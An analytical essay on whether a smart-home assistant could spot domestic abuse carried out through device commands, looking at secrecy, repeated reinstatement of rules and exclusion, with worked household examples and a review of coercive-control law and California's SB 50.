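A person can also know that a device exists without knowing what somebody is doing with it. The journalist de Ruyter's article *Husband uses robot vacuum to catch wife cheating then goes to jail* describes a man in Taiwan who used a robot vacuum cleaner at the couple's holiday home to film his wife with another man. She presumably knew that they owned the vacuum cleaner, but he had turned on its camera secretly. He used the footage in their divorce. A court found that he had invaded her privacy, and he went to prison.

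VICE's *How Abusers Are Exploiting Smart Home Devices* describes an English case that shows the same gap more fully. Ross and Catherine Cairns lived with their two daughters in Hale, near Manchester, where a tablet on the kitchen wall controlled the alarm, lighting and heating. Ross, an electronics expert, was the administrator. Catherine mostly used the tablet to switch lights on and off. They separated in 2016 and he moved in with his mother, a five-minute drive away, but the system still recognised him as administrator.

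In August 2017 he came back to mend a fish tank, and while checking the security system on Catherine's phone he read her messages to a man she had dated. She then told her mother in the kitchen that she no longer loved him. Catherine later testified that he was suddenly in the house, repeating that conversation to her. He had been listening through the tablet, using an app on his phone. Catherine switched off the tablet's camera and got an engineer to change the password, but the system still recorded remote connections in October.

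In May 2018 a court convicted him of stalking and harassment. At trial he claimed that he had connected only to adjust the lights or the television volume, though VICE reports that he later admitted eavesdropping. An appeal overturned the stalking conviction but left the harassment conviction in place, with a three-year ban on contacting her. He had also broken into her dating account and posted an intimate picture, so the harassment conviction cannot be attributed to the tablet alone.

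*A Domestic Violence Dystopia*, an article in the California Law Review, says that Ross "hacked" the tablet. But the manufacturer's spokesman thought Ross seemed to be using the system as normal and had not told Catherine exactly how it worked. He thought the engineer had probably changed the password for the alarm but not for the administrator account. If that is right, Ross used a valid login and an ordinary feature. He never had to ask the system to keep a secret, so an assistant checking for such requests would have found none.

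Catherine found out because her husband knew something he shouldn't have. In virtually every case Knittel collected, the abuser was using a device without the survivor's knowledge, and survivors usually became suspicious because the abuser had "surprising knowledge". Many never found the device. Knittel's participants had identified themselves as survivors of this kind of abuse, so their accounts cannot show how much of it is secret overall. They do suggest that when it is secret, what the abuser says reveals it sooner than anything in the device.

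Some secret abuse will never go through a home assistant. Seven of the 32 device types that Stephenson and colleagues catalogued are made for covert spying, including hidden microphones and spy cameras. A person who buys one has little reason to connect it to the household's assistant.

### Good reasons to hide something

A woman planning a surprise party asks the assistant to turn off the door announcements on Saturday afternoon and not to tell her husband why. She is hiding something from a named person who lives there, so the request has the features that looked most suspicious in the door alert. But the change lasts a few hours, she will explain everything by evening, and nobody loses anything. An assistant that knew only part of the plan would have to guess the rest.

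A burglar alarm is an easier case, because the person it is meant to surprise doesn't live there, and few people would want an intruder to be told about it. But the sensors record the family and the cleaner every day, even if no burglar ever comes. A requester who hides an automation rule from strangers can end up hiding it from the household too.

The hardest case is a woman whose partner is violent. If she still lives with him, she may want her phone to vibrate when he opens the front door, so that she can end a call to a helpline before he reaches the room. If she has left, she may want a discreet camera by the door to record him breaking a court order. She needs concealment in both situations, and an assistant could endanger her by refusing or by announcing the new rule to everybody on the account. Leonie Tanczer, who researches this kind of abuse at University College London, told VICE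 that an abuser who realises somebody has changed a password may become more dangerous. Learning that his partner has set an alert for his arrival could plausibly have the same effect.

Knittel describes how survivors also have to watch the abuser and the house for clues while trying not to reveal that they are looking. A survivor might ask a home assistant which devices are recording and add that nobody else should see the question. Taken literally, this is a request to hide something from a partner, but it comes from the victim. *A Domestic Violence Dystopia* explains that such evidence is worth collecting because the abuser's own device may hold the only other record of what he did. An American network of domestic violence organisations advises survivors to document odd account activity and to film strange device behaviour as it happens.

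An abuser and a survivor can both say that they are hiding a device for safety, so the stated reason doesn't distinguish them. One of Knittel's interviewees, whom she calls Maggie, had a baby with a man and then broke up with him. He began to call her whenever she went out, and asked whether the baby was ill when she had just been to the clinic. Her new boyfriend eventually noticed a camera behind the television. Her ex had secretly installed it while visiting his son, and when she confronted him he said he needed to make sure that she and the baby were safe. A survivor with a hidden camera would truthfully give almost the same reason. She may also be less willing to explain herself, because her partner could read what she tells a shared assistant in its history.

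A request to conceal a command suggests that something may be wrong between two people in the household, but it doesn't show which of them is dangerous.

### Control in the open

An abuser may also want the other person to know about the command. *A Domestic Violence Dystopia* cites legal scholars who describe abusers boiling a kettle remotely to remind a survivor that they are watching. Boiling the kettle does no damage, so the tactic depends on her noticing it. According to the article, technology gives abusers "a sense of omnipresence", because a survivor who cannot see her abuser still knows he could be watching.

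The door alert works similarly. A man who keeps it secret learns when his wife goes out. If he tells her about it, she may stop going out, and he no longer has to check his phone. Telling her is worse here than keeping the alert secret, even though "told" sounds like the second most respectful of the four degrees.

People behave differently around devices they know about, even without a threat. In the survey by Cobb and colleagues, thirty respondents said they had avoided a device, moved a conversation or cut a visit short. One wrote of trying never to appear to be in a compromising situation. These people mostly have nothing to fear from the device's owner, so someone who does would presumably go further.

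It is not known how often coercive control is open and how often it is hidden. Interviews by Stephenson and colleagues revealed a lot of spying through devices that the victim knew about, but a victim who knows about a baby monitor may not know when somebody is listening to it. An abuser can also use both open and hidden control. COPFS's *Domestic abuser jailed after hiding listening devices in ex-partner's home*, a notice from Scotland's public prosecutor, describes a Glasgow man, Darren Querns, who hid listening devices in a woman's home. He also admitted checking her phone and social media and questioning her about who she had been in contact with, in order to control her. She would almost certainly have known about the questioning.

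A test for secrecy would fail to flag the man with the kettle, along with every other abuser who acts openly. Telling everyone in the house about each new rule is the natural remedy for secrecy, but it would not hinder him much either, and the notices might even convey his threat for him.

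## Whether the command repeats and continues after objection

An assistant can't detect open abuse by looking for secrecy, but an abuser who acts openly usually has to repeat a command to control his partner. Cutting off her internet for one evening gives him very little control. She is much worse off if he cuts it off every evening, and again each time she turns it back on.

### What the law counts as a pattern

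In England and Wales, section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it an offence to engage "repeatedly or continuously" in controlling or coercive behaviour towards another person. The two people must also be "personally connected", as partners, former partners, relatives or parents of the same child. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, either by making them fear violence on at least two occasions or causing serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The offence also requires that the perpetrator knows or ought to know that the behaviour will have this effect.

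The government's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), explains that "repeatedly" means on two or more occasions and "continuously" means on an ongoing basis. The Act sets no time limit between occasions. Two events ten years apart would probably not count, but incidents on birthdays and anniversaries can count. The guidance tells police to look for a pattern because a perpetrator's conduct may not seem abusive in isolation. Its list of possible serious effects on a victim includes losing phone and internet access and having to follow rules.

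Parliament has since widened the offence. From April 2023 it has also covered former partners and relatives who do not live with the victim, so a man who has moved out but still controls the router could now commit it. The official text, current to 10 June 2026, includes this change, with a note that others may come into force later.

The Australian state of New South Wales has had a similar offence since July 2024. Its *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* requires a "course of conduct", which it also defines as repeated or continuous behaviour, and requires courts to consider the behaviours as a whole. Unlike in England, the prosecution must prove that the perpetrator intended to coerce or control the victim. But it need not prove that the conduct affected the victim, as long as a reasonable person would have thought it likely to cause fear of violence or serious disruption.

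The Judicial Commission of NSW, the state's judicial training body, describes the offence in the same terms in *Domestic violence offences*, a summary it reviewed in September 2026. However, the government is reviewing the law, and public submissions closed on 28 August 2026, according to the Western NSW Community Legal Centre. Scotland's *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018* itself requires behaviour on at least two occasions. It also covers behaviour directed at a person through property, which could presumably include a router. The official copy of the Act lists no outstanding changes.

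Figures from New South Wales suggest that much of a pattern of abuse lies outside any one device. BOCSAR's *Coercive Control Monitoring Report December 2025*, from the state's crime-statistics bureau, counts 473 incidents that police recorded in the first 18 months. Each incident is a whole course of conduct, and on average it involved four kinds of controlling behaviour. Harassment, monitoring or tracking appeared in 56% of them, financial abuse in 52% and humiliation in 46%. An assistant might have a record of the tracking but would have little evidence of the financial abuse or humiliation. Even with interviews and witnesses, the authorities had laid only 22 charges.

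### Why repetition alone is not a signal

A standing rule repeats by design, so an assistant that flagged any command occurring twice would flag every bedtime schedule on its second night. Abusive and harmless schedules both repeat, so learning that a schedule repeats does not change the odds that it is abusive. A court can separate the cases using the statute's other conditions, such as fear or distress, but an assistant cannot interview anyone about them.

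It is also unclear what would count as an occasion. If a man gives one instruction that causes 14 cut-offs, he could be said to have acted once, 14 times or continuously. It is more useful for an assistant to count people's actions than devices' actions, and to separate four possible meanings of "persistence".

How long a rule stays in force is poor evidence of abuse, because people also tend to leave harmless rules in place when nobody minds them. Duration does affect the severity of harm, since a year without evening internet is far worse for the affected person than a week.

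How often an automation runs depends mostly on its trigger. In a family of five, a front-door alert might go off 20 times a day and a Wi-Fi cut-off once. These counts don't measure how determined the requester is. Counting the requester's new instructions would be better, but it would mainly pick out people who often adjust the heating.

Escalation means that the restrictions become stricter or more numerous. The cut-off might move from ten o'clock to nine and then eight, or the user might add a door alert and lock the garage. The Australian figures give some reason to take this seriously, because recorded cases usually combined several kinds of control. But home-automation enthusiasts also add rules often, and parents tighten the hours before exams. Escalation is stronger evidence of abuse when every new rule restricts the same adult, though an assistant may not be able to tell whether this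 is the case.

Reinstatement means restoring a rule after someone else has overridden it. It is probably the most informative of the four when that person is an adult who objects to the rule. An override is often the system's only record of what the affected person wants, and it also changes what the requester knows. The man who turned off the heating from an airport may have thought the house was empty, but he can hardly still think so if he turns it off again after somebody has turned it on. This also matters in English law, because section 76 depends partly on what the perpetrator knew or ought to have known.

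A command should count as repeated after an objection only if a person makes a new decision to reinstate it. A schedule that runs again the next evening does not count, nor does a router that returns to its old settings after a power cut.

### Two weeks of "turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm"

Suppose a system keeps a complete log of the Wi-Fi command for two weeks. Two people have accounts, and at first both can change the rule.

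| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The account holder sets a nightly cut-off at 10pm |
| 2–3 | The rule runs, and nobody changes anything |
| 4 | The other user turns the Wi-Fi back on at 10.12pm |
| 5 | The rule runs, and the other user turns the Wi-Fi back on at 10.05pm |
| 6 | The other user deletes the rule in the afternoon, and the Wi-Fi stays on all night |
| 7 | The account holder restores the rule at 6pm |
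| 8 | The rule runs, and nobody changes anything |
| 9 | The other user turns the Wi-Fi back on at 10.04pm, and the account holder turns it off two minutes later |
| 10 | The account holder removes the other user's permission to control the Wi-Fi |
| 11–14 | The rule runs, and nobody changes anything |

The rule cuts the connection on 13 of the 14 nights, but the account holder acts on only four days. On days 7 and 9 the account holder reverses what the other user did, and on day 10 removes the override. A program that checked only the last four days would detect no conflict.

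If the account holder is a mother and the other user is her 13-year-old son, nothing in the log is odd. He finds the control on day 4, uses it again on day 5 and goes further on day 6. By day 10 she has lost patience and reinstates the rule. Parents who set a bedtime usually expect to enforce it. Section 76 does not apply to a person responsible for a child under 16 because, according to the guidance, child cruelty law covers abuse in that situation. Parental authority has limits, but a teenager's objection to a bedtime is not evidence of abuse.

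The log could also come from the four flatmates who voted for a cut-off. One of them has since taken an online evening job, so she turns the Wi-Fi back on to work. The account holder restores the rule because the other two still want it. Removing her permission on day 10 is high-handed and could lose her the job, but she can argue with him, use her phone's data or call another vote. Neither the English offence nor the New South Wales one applies to them unless they are related or have been a couple, though one flatmate can still bully another. The disability organisation PWDA supports extending the New South Wales offence to other relationships, a question raised in the Australian review.

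Now suppose the two users are the partner without mobile data and the man who wants to cut her off from her sister. On day 4 she turns the Wi-Fi back on to finish a call. He restores the rule on day 7, remarking that she has looked tired lately, and removes her permission on day 10. The log shows no further changes from her after that, because she can no longer make any, or perhaps because of something he told her on day 9 that no device recorded.

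In an English court, he might claim to have acted in her best interests. That defence works only if his behaviour was also reasonable and did not make her fear violence. The guidance stresses that adults may make decisions others consider unwise, which would include staying up late.

The same entries could come from a woman protecting herself. She might be the account holder, while a former partner who still has a login keeps turning the Wi-Fi back on because an indoor camera needs it. Removing his access is a sensible precaution if she can do it safely, but an assistant that treated reinstatement as proof of abuse would accuse her. The law carries a similar risk, and New South Wales requires reviews of its offence to consider whether the authorities may mistake victims for perpetrators.

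Reinstating a command over another adult's objection therefore shows that the two adults want different things and that one is prepared to overrule the other. If the same person then removes the other's ability to override the command, later objections can no longer appear in the log. This strengthens the evidence but still does not distinguish the couple from the flatmates. To tell them apart, an assistant would need to know how the two people are related and what losing Wi-Fi means to the one who objected.

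This signal also misses some of the worst cases, because a person who is frightened enough may never touch the control. Her log would show the rule being set on day 1 and then 13 nights with no changes, just like the log of a household where everyone is happy with the rule.

### How common override disputes are

Ordinary households argue about shared devices too. In *Thermostat wars*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) analysed 1,568 diary observations from 112 people about their interactions with others at home over temperature. They sorted these interactions into conflicts, compromises and agreements, and noted that people often depart from the thermostat's programmed settings.

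Thermostat adjustments were more likely on days with an agreement or a compromise, so a changed setting does not necessarily mean there was a quarrel. If one person turns the heating up at seven and another turns it down at nine, they may be keeping to a deal. Men were more likely to report agreements and compromises, while women were marginally more likely to report conflicts. The study does not establish why, but the difference is a reason to be cautious when a requester says everybody agreed.

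*You, Me, and IoT* (2020) reports a survey of 508 people, in which 23% said that connected devices had caused disagreements in their household and 49% said the devices had improved their relationships. Active disagreements about surveillance were rarer, at 9%. Fifteen percent had used connected products to monitor someone else's behaviour.

Neither study measured how often one adult restores a setting after another has overridden it, so neither can provide a false-alarm rate. Both suggest that an assistant that treated every dispute over a device as abuse would mostly flag ordinary arguments.

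A thermostat dispute may also be a poor guide to a Wi-Fi dispute. Two people in one room can't have it at both 18 and 22 degrees, so each has an obvious reason to change the setting back. An adult who cuts off another adult's internet usually gains less from it. Reimposing a setting that someone has undone is probably better evidence of abuse when the requester has little to gain except the other person's compliance.

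The design of a system can also keep a dispute out of the log. *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (2024) proposes settling clashes between users by rank, using a tree with an administrator at the top in which each user may add others below them. The higher-ranked user's rule always wins, though clashes between users of equal rank remain a problem. Under such a scheme, a husband who added his wife's account could outrank her, and her attempt to restore the Wi-Fi on day 4 would fail. If the system did not record failed attempts, the log would show no dispute.

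Some people cannot even try to reverse a command because they have no control over the device. *KRATOS* (2019), which proposes finer permissions for shared homes, describes the platforms of its time as mostly giving a user full control or none. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) treats this lack of control partly as a matter of physical safety, since people without control of an account may still need to use the lights, heating and doors.

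### What an assistant would need to detect the pattern

An assistant would need memory that lasts across conversations to recognise that a command had been reinstated. On day 7 the account holder might just repeat "turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm", and a model without that memory would treat this as a new and ordinary request. The Home Assistant platform's context fields contain no history of earlier conversations.

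The assistant would also have to tell people apart. If everybody uses one tablet with one login, the entries for days 1, 4 and 7 look like one person who keeps changing their mind. Voice recognition could distinguish two speakers, but it wouldn't help when they tap a screen. If someone unplugs the router and plugs it back in, the gap in the connection looks like a fault.

Even with a good memory and reliable identification, the assistant would miss whatever happened elsewhere. Suppose the account holder speaks to it only on day 1 and does everything else in the router manufacturer's app. The assistant's history then contains one request about bedtime. If it could read the router's settings, it might find that the rule had disappeared and come back, but not necessarily who was responsible. If the account holder instead forbids the other person to touch the Wi-Fi, neither the history nor the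 settings would show it.

### How the log could help or harm the affected person

A complete log could help a victim. *Controlling or coercive behaviour* lists device logs, smart speaker evidence and smart doorbell footage among the material police can use. It also notes that a case too weak to charge at first may grow stronger as the behaviour continues. Dated entries showing that a man restored a rule after his partner deleted it would help prove that he acted repeatedly and had reason to know she objected. But the guidance warns officers not to rely too heavily on digital evidence, because perpetrators may delete it. The account holder is often best placed to delete it.

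He can also use the log against her. It records that she was awake at 10.12pm on day 4 and each time she went against his rule. If her account gives her no access to the history, he could question her about entries she has never seen. The guidance advises police to consider the danger to a victim if the perpetrator discovers that she is keeping a diary. A household log poses a similar danger because he may already be reading it.

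He might show it to the police as proof that she keeps interfering with the family's rules. The guidance describes perpetrators who make false allegations against their victims, and others who persuade professionals that they are controlling the victim for the victim's own safety.

Any conclusion the assistant stored would add to the danger, because if he found a note about possible coercive control in the history, he might assume she had complained about him. The assistant could instead keep only a count of reinstatements, without times and out of his sight. This would reveal much less about her evenings, but it would also give her much less to show a court, and the assistant can't know in advance whether she will need the full record.

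## Who is shut out, and from what

The flatmates' Wi-Fi cut-off runs every night, but it applies to all four of them, including the account holder who entered the command. The other three could fairly complain if he exempted his own laptop, and a flatmate would have a much stronger complaint if he blocked only her phone.

A rule is an exclusion if it restricts one particular person but not the requester. How worrying the exclusion is depends on what the restricted person loses.

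"Turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm" excludes nobody as worded, although a version that named one person's phone would exclude that person. The general command can still cut off only one person. If a man turns off everyone's Wi-Fi, including his own, but he has mobile data and his partner doesn't, only she loses internet access. An assistant probably can't tell who has mobile data. "Alert me when the front door opens" shuts nobody out, however it is worded, so checking who is shut out won't detect abusive monitoring.

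Ordinary households often exclude named people. They delete the access code of a cleaner who has changed jobs, a lodger who has moved out or a guest who stayed for the weekend, and none of these people loses anything they still need.

### Ranking the losses

The five kinds of loss below are ranked from most to least serious, based on how soon each could injure someone and whether that person could make up for it with what they have left.

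1. Leaving the building. A person who cannot get out during a fire may die before anybody she calls can reach her. Someone who can get out can ask a neighbour for most of the other things on this list.
2. Calling for help. With a working phone, a person can reach an ambulance, a locksmith or a sister with a car. Without one, every other loss is likely to last longer.
3. Heat and light. A healthy adult in a cold house has hours to find a coat or go somewhere warmer. A baby or a frail person has less time, and anyone can fall on dark stairs.
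4. Transport. Losing the use of a car can cost somebody a job or a hospital appointment, but there is often a bus, a taxi or a friend who can drive.
5. Entertainment. Missing a film is annoying but doesn't injure anyone.

California's Family Code somewhat supports taking the first four more seriously, although it does not rank them. The California Legislature's *Connected devices* (SB 50, 2025) amended the section that gives examples of coercive control. Those examples include unreasonably isolating someone from sources of support, depriving them of basic necessities, and controlling their movements, communications or access to services. Entertainment would have to come under "daily behavior", which the section also mentions.

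Circumstances can change the order. For someone who lives ten miles from the nearest neighbour, losing the car is close to losing the ability to leave. Wi-Fi has no fixed place in the list, because the same connection carries films and calls for help. If the affected person has mobile data, a ten o'clock cut-off mostly takes away her entertainment, but if she has neither mobile data nor a landline, she may be unable to call anyone.

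An override can turn a serious loss into a minor one, but only if the person knows about it, can reach it and is not too frightened to use it. A spare key does not help someone who doesn't know where it is. Mobile data is a weak override if the abuser pays for the phone and can cancel the contract.

The ranking measures how much harm a restriction could do, not how likely it is to be abusive. Locking the front door could trap someone inside, for example, but most people do it every night and very few of them are imprisoning anyone.

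### Five versions of "keep the garage locked"

Suppose a man lives with his wife and her adult brother. The garage has a powered door with a keypad, and he is the account holder. He could mean any of five things by the command.

| Version | Who cannot open the garage | What the wife loses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked for everyone at night | All three, until morning | Use of the garage overnight |
| Locked, and everyone has a code | Nobody in the house | Nothing |
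| Locked except for the requester | The wife and her brother | Whatever she keeps in there |
| The wife's code removed | The wife | Whatever she keeps in there |
| The wife's code removed, with her car inside | The wife | Her transport |

The first version is routine. It protects the garage when a burglar is most likely to come, and it applies to the husband too, as long as he doesn't unlock the door from his phone whenever he likes. If his wife works night shifts, she has a practical objection, but he could resolve it by changing the hours.

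The second is the most reassuring of the five because it keeps strangers out and lets everyone else come and go, but it still allows some monitoring. Google's *Learn about Family Accounts and how to share access to your Nest* describes a "Home Entry Only" level of access for homes with a particular smart lock. Someone with this access contributes to the history of when people are home or away but cannot view it. The wife could open the garage freely while her husband keeps a record of each time she does.

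In the third version, the husband exempts himself and shuts out both of the others. This could be reasonable, even though it looks selfish. He may be the joiner with several thousand pounds' worth of tools, and the others may have no reason to go in there. The rule doesn't single anyone out, though in a household of two it would, because "everyone except me" would mean his wife. An assistant that knew how many people lived in the house could allow for this, but the command doesn't include that information.

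The fourth version of the request is the first that doesn't look routine. A lock keeps out burglars and small children just as well when the wife has a code, so deleting hers makes the garage almost no safer and mainly keeps her out. If the husband were worried about his tools, he would presumably have removed her brother's code as well.

There may still be an innocent reason for removing her code, such as that she lost the phone on which she kept it or gave the code to a builder. She would then normally get a new one soon afterwards, and an assistant with access to the keypad's settings could check whether she had. Removing a code without replacing it is therefore better evidence of exclusion than the removal alone, but the assistant has to wait to see whether she gets a new one.

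The fifth version is slightly stronger evidence of abuse than the fourth, since the husband could have let his wife drive out before he deleted an old code. But the versions differ more in how much harm she could suffer if the assistant wrongly assumes that he means well. She may be unable to get to work or to leave him, whereas in the fourth version she may be unable to get at her bicycle. An assistant often won't know that her car is there, so it can't tell the two versions apart.

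Even the fifth version can be innocent if it lasts only one evening. She may have drunk too much at a party, having asked him beforehand not to let her drive.

She may also have an override, such as a metal key that would let her in even if her code stopped working. Powered garage doors usually have a manual release for power cuts. She could use it if a door leads from the house into the garage and she is strong enough to lift the main door. If the garage is detached, the release may be locked inside, where she can't reach it.

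Reports of people losing control of locks concern front doors more often than garages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, repeats accounts that domestic violence shelters gave The New York Times in 2018. Women had called to say that the codes on their front-door locks changed every day and they could not work out why, and some thought they were going crazy.

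### When a survivor removes someone's access

Suppose the wife holds the account and her husband has been violent. He moved out in March, and in May she deletes his code for the garage. She doesn't tell him or give him a new code, and his motorbike is still inside.

Her request matches the fifth version in every way a home assistant could check. It excludes one named adult but not her, deprives him of a vehicle, and shows signs of secrecy. If he still has a login and restores his code, and she deletes it again, there will be persistence too. An assistant that combined these signals would rate her request as more suspicious than that of a man who cut off his partner's internet once.

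Refusing her could be dangerous. According to the same committee analysis, violence often gets worse when a victim leaves. It cites a Canadian support service's figure that 77% of killings related to domestic violence happen on separation. The service is an advocacy organisation and its figure may depend on how it defines separation, but even a much lower figure would be a good reason not to leave a violent man with a way into the building.

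The obvious difference between the two cases is that he no longer lives there. An assistant might infer this from several weeks without any sign of his phone, but it would have to keep the kind of record that abusers also use. That record would also be easy to misread. If a woman flees to her sister's for two weeks, her husband can say that she has moved out and ask the assistant to remove her code, and the sensor data would match his claim.

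Even when the assistant complies, the change may alert the abuser, just as a new password can. WomensLaw's *Abuse Using Technology*, a guide for survivors, warns that the change may also erase evidence of his access, and suggests making a safety plan with a domestic violence advocate.

Many survivors cannot remove an abuser's access because the abuser is often the named account holder, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025). The committee also quotes a 2018 warning that remotely changing the temperature or turning on the lights may not violate a no-contact order.

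### How SB 50 works

SB 50 lets a survivor ask the company behind a device to remove the abuser's access to it. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 13 October 2025 as Chapter 676 of that year's statutes, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

A survivor, or a representative she designates, sends a "device protection request" to the account manager. The account manager is whoever provides the device's user accounts and has authority over access to them, normally a company rather than the account holder at home. A survivor is someone against whom another person has committed, or allegedly committed, a "covered act", or someone who cares for such a person. Covered acts include domestic violence, false imprisonment, human trafficking and many sexual offences, and no conviction is required.

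The request must identify the devices and the person to be removed. It must also include two kinds of proof:

- Proof of the abuse. This can be a signed affidavit from a licensed health professional, a licensed social worker or a victim services provider. A restraining order, a police report or another official record will also do.
- Proof that the survivor has "exclusive legal possession or control" of the device, such as a divorce decree, a restraining order or another document that shows it.

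Restraining orders appear in both lists, so a single order could serve as both proofs if its terms cover the device.

The company must act within two business days of receiving a complete request. It must either end the perpetrator's access and confirm this to the survivor, or tell her how to reset the device to remove every account holder. The reset must work without a password or PIN for someone physically near the device. That helps a survivor whose abuser set everything up, but an abuser in the house could presumably use the same method. A reset may also destroy the kind of evidence that WomensLaw mentions.

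The company may not charge a fee, refuse because of unpaid bills or require anyone else's approval. It may not tell the perpetrator that his access has ended or give him information about any new account. It must keep the survivor's documents confidential and dispose of them within 90 days, although it may keep a record that she met the conditions. A company that breaks these rules, or a perpetrator who keeps using access he has lost, risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device.

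SB 50 does not apply to devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports. It also excludes accessories that connect only through another device and that nobody can control separately. Mobile phone companies are exempt because a federal law, the Safe Connections Act of 2022, already requires them to separate a survivor's line from a contract shared with the abuser. The exemption covers the whole company, so read literally it would also cover a router the company supplies for home internet.

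Carmakers are exempt too, since California has a separate law for connected vehicles. Part of that law requires carmakers to let drivers end remote access that somebody could use to track them. According to Davis Vanguard's *Cabaldon Bill Draws Fire as Advocates Say Auto Industry Delay Endangers Domestic* (2026), the Consumer Federation of California objected in June to SB 719, a bill that would delay this requirement from July 2026 until 2031. If the delay became law, a woman who got her car out of the garage might still be unable to stop her husband from following it on his phone.

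### Objections and early practice

The Senate passed SB 50 by 38 to 0 and the Assembly by 79 to 0. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025) records no formal opposition, but some media and technology companies told the committee that the penalty should apply to each request, not to each device. They argued that counting devices would overstate the harm, since a home security system may have several cameras. Senator Angelique Ashby, who wrote the bill, answered that the abuse happens at the level of the device, and her version became law. The companies' objection is reasonable for a set of identical cameras, but a lock and a bedroom camera can be used to do quite different kinds of harm, and one penalty for both would ignore that.

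The final text also lets a company choose between ending the perpetrator's access and offering a reset. In the July 2025 version, a company could offer a reset only if it was technically unable to end the access. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 50* (2025) says that the Assembly's amendments "loosen the obligations" on account managers. The change matters to a survivor who is not technically confident, because she has to do the reset herself and then set up the device again.

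An earlier draft assumed that companies might formally notify the perpetrator, and required them to warn the survivor when they would do so. The privacy committee proposed banning the notice altogether, though the perpetrator may still guess what has happened when his app stops working.

Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* shows how one company applies the law. The page sends survivors to the general customer-service contact page, lists the four things a request must contain and gives examples of acceptable documents. It says Amazon will either end the perpetrator's access or explain how to reset the device. It does not mention the two-day deadline, so a survivor who relied on it would not know when Amazon was late.

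Before the law took effect, Casey Gwinn, founder of the Alliance for HOPE International, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a Local News Matters report that nobody was being paid to help survivors make requests. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 50 (Ashby)* (2025) had expected the state's Department of Justice to hire one analyst, partly for this purpose, but one person could not do much of that work for all of California. There do not seem to be any public figures on how many requests companies have received or granted, or how many were made in bad faith, so it is too early to say whether the law works.

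### Deciding by documents

A company that receives a request under SB 50 checks the documents submitted with it, so a judge, police officer, doctor or social worker has usually dealt with the case first. The company does not have to interpret anyone's commands or find out whether the perpetrator turned off the heating while the victim was at home, hid a door alert or restored a rule she had deleted.

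This distinguishes the two garage lockouts better than a log could. The survivor whose husband moved out may have a restraining order that gives her the house. The husband who wants to strand his wife probably has no such order. Documents can also mislead, since a police report may record only an allegation, which an abuser can make too. He would still need to prove exclusive possession, which is harder to fake. But the company doesn't have to hear the other person's side and may not tell them that they have lost access.

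The requirement of exclusive possession also shuts out most couples who still live together. A wife who shares a house with her husband can hardly show that the front-door lock is hers alone, even if she has a doctor's affidavit about his violence. An earlier bill by Ashby, which failed, would have helped her in its first version. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1000 (Ashby)*, that version, from 2024, also accepted a device "fixed within their home or vehicle", which would include a lock on a door that both of them use. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2024) shows that by May of that year the test was exclusive legal possession or control.

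One argument for the narrower test is that when two people live together, a company that removes one of them may be locking that person out of their home. The broader test would also have let an abuser with a false police report remove his wife, because the lock is on his home too. But the narrower test doesn't help while an abuser is in the house and can use every device in it.

A victim who lives with her abuser can go to court instead. Under the section of the Family Code that SB 50 amended, a judge can order someone to stop "disturbing the peace" of another person, which can include coercive control through connected devices. The judge considers all the circumstances, so a pattern of commands could count as evidence. But to get an order, she has to be able to reach a court without her abuser stopping her, and he may retaliate when he finds out.

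SB 50 also gives a victim no way to get back access that a perpetrator has taken from her. It only provides a way to remove his access. The wife whose code disappeared while her car was in the garage cannot ask the company to restore it.

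## The relationship between the two people, and who has authority

Under SB 50, a company can decide who should control a lock by reading a court order, but hardly any household has a document establishing who may cut off whose internet at night. That authority depends mostly on the relationship between the two people, so presence, secrecy, persistence and exclusion mean different things in different homes.

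### One restriction in six households

Suppose a requester blocks another person's phone from the Wi-Fi at ten every night. That person has no mobile data, so the block cuts off all their internet access. They object and turn the connection back on, and the next day the requester restores the block. In each of the six homes below, the log shows that the phone was blocked and that the block was later restored.

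In the first home, a father blocks his eight-year-old daughter's phone. His authority comes from his responsibility to look after her. He doesn't need her consent, though it would be sensible to explain the rule. Her mother's agreement matters more, and if the parents disagree, holding the account doesn't give either of them the final say. His authority ends when the rule stops serving the child. If the parents have separated, for example, a block timed to stop her calling her mother would be hard to defend. His authority as a father also extends only to his child. In Knittel's interviews, Maggie's ex was the father of her baby, but that gave him no right to monitor Maggie.

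If the daughter is 17, her father is still responsible for her, but she can make many decisions herself. A bedtime cut-off falls far short of the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. However, the exemption for parents ends when a child turns 16, so a father who also tracked her and isolated her from her friends could in principle commit it. Her consent would probably be an agreement she can renegotiate, such as eleven o'clock in term time and no limit at weekends. *The House Rules for a Smart Home*, from Technology Networks, describes a survey of 425 Americans about device permissions, from which researchers derived different defaults for teenagers and younger children.

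A standing rule can keep running after the person who set it has lost the authority to impose it. For example, a block that a father set when his daughter was eight will still apply on her eighteenth birthday unless someone removes it, even though he would then be restricting another adult.

In the third home, a woman blocks the phone of her father, who has dementia and has twice given his bank details to strangers late at night. Being his daughter does not give her authority over him. She may have some because he can no longer judge this particular risk, or because he gave her a legal power to act for him while he still could. Either way, it covers only decisions he can't make himself. He may be unable to recognise a fraud but still able to decide to stay up watching old football matches, so she should look for a way to prevent the fraud that still lets him watch them.

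She could ask for his consent when he is most alert, or go by what he said he wanted early in the illness. If he turns the Wi-Fi back on, he may be objecting or he may have forgotten the rule, but his distress should count either way. *Strangers in the Room* (2020), which asked people about imagined situations in connected homes, found that participants thought the benefits of devices for relatives outweighed concerns about the relatives' autonomy. That judgment is easier to accept when a device helps someone than when it takes something away.

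In the fourth home, a man blocks his wife's phone. He has no authority over her bedtime, even if he pays the bill, so the block is acceptable only if she consents. That means she knows what it does, can refuse it without fear and can end it whenever she likes. She might well ask him to set one because she wants more sleep, but once she objects, he has no justification for restoring it.

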